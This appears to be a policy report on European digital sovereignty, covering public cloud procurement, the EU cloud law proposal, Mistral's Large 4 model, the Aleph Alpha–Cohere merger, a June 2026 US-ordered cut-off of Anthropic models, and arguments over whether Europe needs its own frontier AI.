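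American retaliation is a real risk. In December 2025 the US trade representative named SAP, Mistral and Siemens among European companies that could face fees or restrictions in America if the EU continued what Washington considered discrimination against American technology companies. Washington was then complaining about the EU's digital rules and taxes, but a law that excludes American clouds from public contracts would give it a stronger argument. SAP sells far more in the United States than it could hope to gain in sales to German ministries.

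The free-traders also expect preference to protect Europe's own incumbents, and the telephone companies' position partly supports this view. Their association, Connect Europe (2026), asks for public demand that creates "real market opportunities for European providers", which include its own members. But it urges caution about extending compulsory sovereignty rules to private operators of critical services, such as telephone companies, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*. The companies would like the state to buy European while they remain free to buy from anyone. The Commission has tried to spread the benefits by asking governments to aim for at least a quarter of their cloud and AI purchasing to go to innovative small and medium-sized firms, but this target is not binding.

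CCIA Europe probably exaggerates how much of the market would close. Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the think tank Open Future, fear that the law will preserve the status quo. They estimate that around 70 percent of public-sector activities would need only level 1, which American companies can meet, and they note that level 2 leaves room for hyperscalers' "sovereign clouds". The sovereignty assessment does not cover chips. The dispute is therefore about the remaining 30 percent, and how many of those activities governments place at level 3 or 4. The association's concern about private companies is better founded. The Commission could later use a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can veto but cannot amend, to require banks or energy suppliers to assess their clouds and reduce the risks.

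### Is security of supply worth a premium?

Supporters of European preference can accept that European services sometimes cost more, because they see the difference as an insurance premium. In 2025, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court, but later that year the court decided to move to openDesk, an open-source office package developed by a company owned by the German state. The American cut-off of access to AI models in June 2026 made the worry about losing access more concrete for AI users.

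Whether the premium is worth paying depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do. Suppose an American service costs a tax authority €10 million a year and a European one €12 million, and suddenly losing the service would cost €100 million. If the European service removed that risk completely, the extra €2 million would be worth paying once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeded 2 percent. For a museum's mailing list, where a cut-off might cost €10,000, almost no premium would be justified. This favours Merz's selective approach over a general rule to buy European.

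A tax authority might insure itself more cheaply by keeping its American provider and paying a European one to hold a tested backup. The Commission's proposal would require governments to consider using several suppliers, and Warso and Irion would make using several the default. A backup is less reliable for AI, because another model may give different answers and the authority would have to test its applications again. It also brings European companies much less revenue, so it does little for a government that wants them to grow.

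### Whose sovereignty?

Digital-rights groups also want to depend less on American companies, but they doubt that citizens gain much if European ones behave the same way. Blankertz, an economist at the German anti-monopoly organisation Rebalance Now, heard the phrase "First innovate, then regulate" throughout the summit. Start-up founders' pitches filled much of the programme. Civil-society speakers got two short contributions at the end of a panel on digital commons, meaning software and other resources that a community maintains for everyone's use. The hyperscalers were not on stage, but Bitkom, a German industry association whose members include several of them, held the largest side event.

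The day after the summit, the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, to lighten its burden on companies (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). A companion proposal would loosen data-protection rules. A few days earlier, EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups that includes Germany's Chaos Computer Club, and more than a hundred other organisations had called the plans the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. French and German officials had backed this "simplification" in Berlin. The German government's account of the summit defines digital sovereignty partly as "removing bureaucratic hurdles", which has little to do with dependence on foreign suppliers.

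The proposed cloud law illustrates what worries these groups. Warso and Irion found that it restricts foreign companies' use of some data from public cloud services to train AI, but it does not expressly stop a provider from training on customers' data inside the EU. General data-protection law still covers personal data, but the Commission wants to loosen that law too. If a hospital moved from Microsoft to a French provider, its patients' data would be safer from American court orders but might be no better protected from being used to train the provider's AI.

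Blankertz also doubts that buying from start-ups weakens the largest companies. By her count, Google has bought or invested in more than 6,000 firms, and it can profit when one of them wins a European contract. This is a good reason to check who owns a supplier, though a minority stake does not give Google control.

These critics want public money to go into open-source software and digital commons. Nobody can withdraw code that a ministry already holds under an open licence, and if one maintenance company raises its prices, another can take over. Blankertz says the most tangible Franco-German product on show in Berlin was a text-editing tool, which most citizens might find more immediately useful than a frontier model. Yet neither Macron nor Merz mentioned the commons initiatives in their closing speeches, and organisers had uninvited one commons representative a week before. The Commission's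 proposal would require public bodies to encourage open-source software and share programs written for them, but Warso and Irion want a firm "open source first" rule. Open code still needs paid maintainers and servers to run on. The approach suits office software better than frontier AI, where most of the cost is in training the model.

The governments reply that lighter rules help European firms grow. Merz said in Berlin that unnecessary regulation must not hold back European innovation. This is partly right, because many compliance costs are fixed. A €200,000 legal bill is a tenth of revenue for a start-up with sales of €2 million, but a negligible share for Google. However, looser rules also help Google, which has more data to use when restrictions are lifted. Exemptions for small companies would help European start-ups without also loosening the rules for the firms they are trying to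 catch up with.

The changes have so far been less one-sided than the critics feared. The AI deal that Parliament and Council negotiators reached in May 2026 postpones some duties for high-risk systems but also bans apps that create fake nude pictures of people, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The data-protection changes have moved more slowly. In June a compromise text in the Council dropped the provisions on cookie consent and on companies' "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI after ambassadors failed to agree on them, according to *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, a blog post by iubenda, which sells privacy software.

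## Mistral, Aleph Alpha and whether Europe needs its own frontier models

Ministries can only buy European AI if European companies make models worth buying. In 2023 the two main candidates were Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Their governments treated them as champions, domestic companies that a state backs to compete with foreign rivals. Mistral still trains large models, but Aleph Alpha has stopped competing at the frontier and agreed to merge with a Canadian company.

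In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, partly because they feared the rules would hurt Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held shares in it. Less than three months after negotiators agreed on the act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral, a supposed European champion, had lobbied them while preparing to work with an American company.

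### Mistral's backers and its layers

One of Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta's AI laboratory in Paris. The French state supports the company with investment, orders and publicity. The public investment bank Bpifrance owns shares, the armed forces ministry has signed a framework agreement with it, and Macron has urged television viewers to download the company's chatbot. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly twice its valuation a year earlier. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says it is spending about €1 billion on research and development this year, according to Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*.

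Mistral trains its models in its own European data centres and plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. It is also a partner in a much larger campus near Paris, along with Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Emirati state fund MGX. Letters from Prometheus' *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance* puts the investment at around €8.5 billion, with the campus opening by 2028 and reaching its full capacity of 1.4 gigawatts in 2030. The site would be the largest in the world if it were running today, but only medium-sized by 2030.

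The questions of supply, law and withdrawal have different answers at each layer of Mistral's business.

| Layer | Supplier | Law that applies | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | US export controls | Installed chips keep working, but Mistral cannot expand |
| Data centres | Mistral and, near Paris, its partners | EU and national law | Little risk at Mistral's own sites |
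| Cloud software | Mistral or, for some customers, Microsoft | EU law; with Microsoft, also the CLOUD Act | Customers need another host with spare capacity |
| Models | Mistral | EU and national law | Downloaded copies keep working |
| Applications | Mistral or other software companies | Depends on the company | Customers need a substitute |

A hospital that uses Mistral's own cloud is fairly well protected from orders from American authorities, though an American court might claim jurisdiction over Mistral because it has an office in California. Mistral made another deal with Microsoft in July 2026, which makes commercial sense because many European companies already buy software from Microsoft. But a hospital that uses the model through Microsoft's cloud has much less protection.

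Chips are the layer of AI where Europe is weakest. But if the US government stopped deliveries, the damage would build up over months, whereas a company that rents an American model can lose access within hours.

### How good is Mistral Large 4?

Mistral presented its latest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. The company released the weights (trained parameters) on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training that raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only around 50 billion for each token (fragment of text), which makes it cheaper to run. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

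Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its lead is small. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to their code, Large 4 scored 19.7 percent and China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3 percent. On a broader coding index, Large 4 tied with GLM-5.3, also Chinese, but used 47 percent fewer tokens per task. Mistral also says Large 4 leads open models in defensive security, but the company's own chart for finding and repairing software flaws shows two Chinese models ahead. Cornelißen places Large 4 behind the best Chinese open models overall.

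The distance to the American frontier is larger. Mistral reports that graders in a blind comparison of code preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 percent of cases, and Anthropic ranks its Fable models above Opus. Mistral is therefore near the top among models that anyone can download, but clearly behind the best models offered as a paid service.

The licence is adapted from the permissive MIT licence. A ministry can download, change and run the model, but the licence restricts companies that want to sell hosting of it. Mistral's previous model came under Apache 2.0, a standard licence without that restriction, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The change protects Mistral's income from its own cloud but is less good for small customers. The parameters take up more than 500 gigabytes even when compressed, so a town hall would need a very expensive server or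 a hosting company, and the licence limits who may offer that service.

### Aleph Alpha's path to Cohere

Jonas Andrulis, who had worked on AI at Apple, co-founded Aleph Alpha in 2019, four years before Mistral was founded. The company offered businesses and public authorities language models that they could run on their own machines. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million from investors including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, welcomed the deal as a success for the country. But the investors spent only about €110 million on shares, and most of the rest was research funding and promised orders.

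Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was below €1 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). In 2024 Andrulis said that a European language model alone was no longer enough of a business, and the company turned to software that helps organisations use AI models from any firm. The Pharia models it released that year had seven billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Mistral Large 4. A model of that size runs on a single graphics chip, so an office can use it to summarise files without sending them elsewhere. Officials in Baden-Württemberg had already tried F13, an Aleph Alpha assistant, for such work.

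This was a reasonable business for a company of its size, but Germany no longer had a challenger to OpenAI. On 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement with Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to firms and governments and has annual recurring revenue of $240 million. The plan had become public in April, with the combined company reportedly valued at $20 billion. Soltys (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Heidelberg will become a research office, and Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer will become chief operating officer.

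The Schwarz Group will invest €500 million and supply computing through its cloud company, StackIT. It is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips, about 26 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. The merger still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed, and neither company appears to have announced its completion by early December.

### Sovereign for whom?

Cohere (2026) describes the merged company as a "transatlantic sovereign AI solution" and promises governance safeguards. The description is fair for Canada, which keeps a headquarters and most likely the larger part of the business. A consortium backed by the Canadian government may invest a further $3 billion, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026).

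Whether foreign courts or authorities can obtain a German authority's data depends on where the model runs. If the authority installs it on its own machines, Cohere has no data to hand over. Hosting it on StackIT, which has a German owner, offers nearly the same protection. If Cohere itself hosts the service, Canadian courts can demand the data, as OVHcloud found in Ontario. American authorities may be able to do so too, since Cohere has offices in San Francisco and New York.

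Under the German definition of digital sovereignty, a Canadian-German supplier is acceptable as long as the customer can leave. The French government's circular is harder to satisfy because it emphasises dependence on non-European suppliers. The Commission's proposed cloud law would admit a Canadian-controlled cloud to level 3 only if the Commission recognised Canada as a partner. StackIT might qualify even if it runs Cohere's model, because the levels apply to cloud services.

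The safeguards will matter most if someone tries to buy Cohere. Berlin has kept some control if the German shareholders can block a sale to an American company. Otherwise, Germany's former champion could become American-owned without any further decision in Germany.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to sort users by nationality on a shared cloud, so it switched the models off for everyone (Stanciuc 2026, *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*). Access returned on 1 July.

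All European customers of the two models lost access to them. *造，还是投降？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, names banks, hospitals and government departments among them, but gives no source and no estimate of the damage. The order was more worrying for Europeans because it had nothing to do with Europe, so they could not have prevented it by settling a dispute with Washington.

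At VivaTech, the big Paris technology fair that opened a few days later, French and German representatives said that sovereignty was the answer and that the time to build it was now, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026). Mistral was the obvious beneficiary, though Stanciuc mentions critics in other EU countries who considered one national champion a weak basis for a European policy.

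The episode proved that an American government can and will cut off access, but it is weaker evidence that Europe needs a frontier model. The withdrawal covered two models for less than three weeks, and a customer with a tested substitute could have continued with somewhat worse results. To be safe from a wider American order, the customer would have to be able to run the substitute without an American company, but it would not have to be the best model in the world.

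### "Build or surrender"

By September the Commission was moving away from the idea of a European frontier model. In her State of the Union address, von der Leyen said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. A year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's future independence, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) note in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*.

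Mensch replied on 15 October with a LinkedIn essay, "Build or surrender", in which he called leaving frontier models to America and China "a fundamental mistake". He had already told the Assemblée nationale's inquiry in May that Europe had two years left, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.

His first argument is about control. The internet runs on open protocols that nobody owns, whereas the owner of a closed AI model can raise the price, forbid some uses or withdraw a version. A state that uses AI to defend its networks must be able to inspect the model, adapt it and rely on continued access to it. What happened in June is good evidence for this part of the argument.

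The argument about cost is looser. Mensch says that Europe built applications on other people's internet platforms and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. But that money pays for office programs, databases and storage as well as AI, and a better Mistral model would not replace Microsoft Office. The figure is a warning of what AI could cost in future. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) gives a more direct example from Jarek Kutylowski, the head of the German translation company DeepL, who says that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

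Mensch's last argument is against relying on open-weight models from abroad. Cornelißen (2026) quotes him in *Mistral-Chef*: "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." A European company can keep the Chinese model it has downloaded, but it cannot decide when the next one appears or under what licence. Cornelißen agrees and applies the same point to Mistral, since a company in Cologne that uses a model from Paris is also using somebody else's. Being subject to European law is a real advantage of Mistral's models, but Mistral decided when to release Large 4 and on what terms, as a Chinese developer would have.

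Like their opponents, Mensch and Kutylowski have interests in this debate. Both run companies that develop their own models, and Mistral is looking for more capital to expand.

### The case for using other people's models

Max Junestrand heads Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers and runs entirely on models it buys from American laboratories. He calls a European frontier laboratory "wishful thinking" and wants Europe to lead in applications instead (Stanciuc, *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*, 2026). Money that governments spend on such a laboratory cannot go to applications like his. In October he described software sovereignty as "kind of an excuse for companies who are not bold enough" (Constantin, *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*, 2026). Legora's approach has served it well, and it raised $550 million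 that month at a valuation of $8.8 billion (Tech.eu, *Legora’s valuation leaps to $8.8BN as raises $550M*, 2026).

Von der Leyen has no product to sell, but a strategy based on using AI suits a Commission with little money to train models. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promised initiatives in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, defence and space, where it says Europe has the data. The Commission's policy is not entirely consistent, since in June it had chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages.

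The best evidence for this camp is how few European companies use AI. In 2025 only 20 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees used it, from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, according to Eurostat figures cited by Huxiu. A better model does not help the other 80 percent. Price is another argument for buying. The Berlin search engine Ecosia halved its costs when it replaced Mistral with Chinese open-weight models run on European servers.

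Ecosia's choice does fairly well on the sovereignty camp's questions, since only its models' developers are foreign. The models still need checking for security flaws and political bias. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

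Junestrand's position is weakest on access. European customers have repeatedly waited longer than Americans for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When Politico asked him whether this was a competitive disadvantage, he said of course it was.

### Bargaining for access

A third group thinks Europe needs frontier models but should negotiate for them. "Europe 2031", a fictional scenario, came out on 11 June, one day before the American order. In it, a European civil servant fails to persuade her superiors to invest in AI, and within five years the Union is close to breaking up. The proposed remedy is much more computing capacity in Europe. According to Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the scenario was written by people with ties to MIT, Google DeepMind and an Oxford institute, among others. Google is among the companies that would gain from the added capacity,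 so the DeepMind connection is relevant, though it does not make the scenario wrong.

Caffarra, the economist behind the EuroStack campaign, objects that the proposal would give hyperscalers energy and permitting incentives in exchange for access to their models (*‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, 2026). She also attacks the policy researcher Anton Leicht, whose "Alliance Engine" proposes joining European industrial data and expertise to American frontier models, in the hope that American laboratories would come to need European factories as well. Caffarra expects further capture instead (*“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, 2026). She too has an interest in the outcome, because her campaign represents companies that want Europe to buy from them.

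She is right that bargaining with the laboratories would not be enough. In June, Anthropic withdrew its models because its government told it to, and no contract with a German carmaker would have prevented that. Data centres on European soil would not have helped either if the same company had controlled the models in them. A deal would need a commitment from Washington, and Europe would need some way to respond to a breach. Factory data also give Europe little leverage once a model has learned from them, because Europe cannot take them back.

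But Caffarra's alternative would not have supplied an equivalent to Fable 5 in June. Caudron avoids this problem by rejecting the race and wanting Europe to concentrate on useful models and adoption. He argues that no superpower could use AI as a weapon against others without bringing down the world order. The June order was not an attack, so it does not refute him, but it showed that a government can cause serious disruption abroad without doing much damage to the wider order.

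### What a fallback would cost

Mensch's case depends partly on whether the best models remain much better than the rest. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four futures, based on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital they take to build. If models become cheap and interchangeable, Junestrand is right and Europe can buy from whoever charges least. If each generation needs more money than the last and the leaders stay ahead, Mensch is right about dependence, but Mistral is also least able to keep up. Huxiu estimates that one frontier generation costs hundreds of millions of euros and the next costs billions. Mistral's €3 billion round equals what Europeans pay American software and cloud providers in a little over four days.

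Staying second is much cheaper. If Mistral trained Large 4 on all 3,800 chips for three months, it would use about 8.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about €33 million at €4 per chip-hour. Experiments, failed attempts and salaries would add a great deal, but a European company could still afford the total. The model would be good enough for most office work and would keep running through an American withdrawal.

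Huxiu compares such a model to Galileo, the European satellite navigation system. GPS was free, but the American military controlled it and degraded the civilian signal until 2000. A European alternative gives Europe a choice even when most people use GPS. The comparison is useful, but a navigation satellite does the same job for more than a decade, while a model falls behind within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for new ones. Side benefits include engineers who learn to train large models at Mistral and may later found their own companies.

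Much of the money now promised is for computing capacity, which both sides can use. At the EU leaders' meeting in Dublin in November 2026, von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres, for about €30 billion. That is roughly €4.3 billion each, half the cost of the campus near Paris. Much of the money will probably go to Nvidia, whose chips could train Mistral's next model or run a Chinese one for a Danish manufacturer. Eight companies made a further pledge in Paris in December. Its value, like that of the promises at the Berlin summit, depends on how much turns into orders for chips and electricity.
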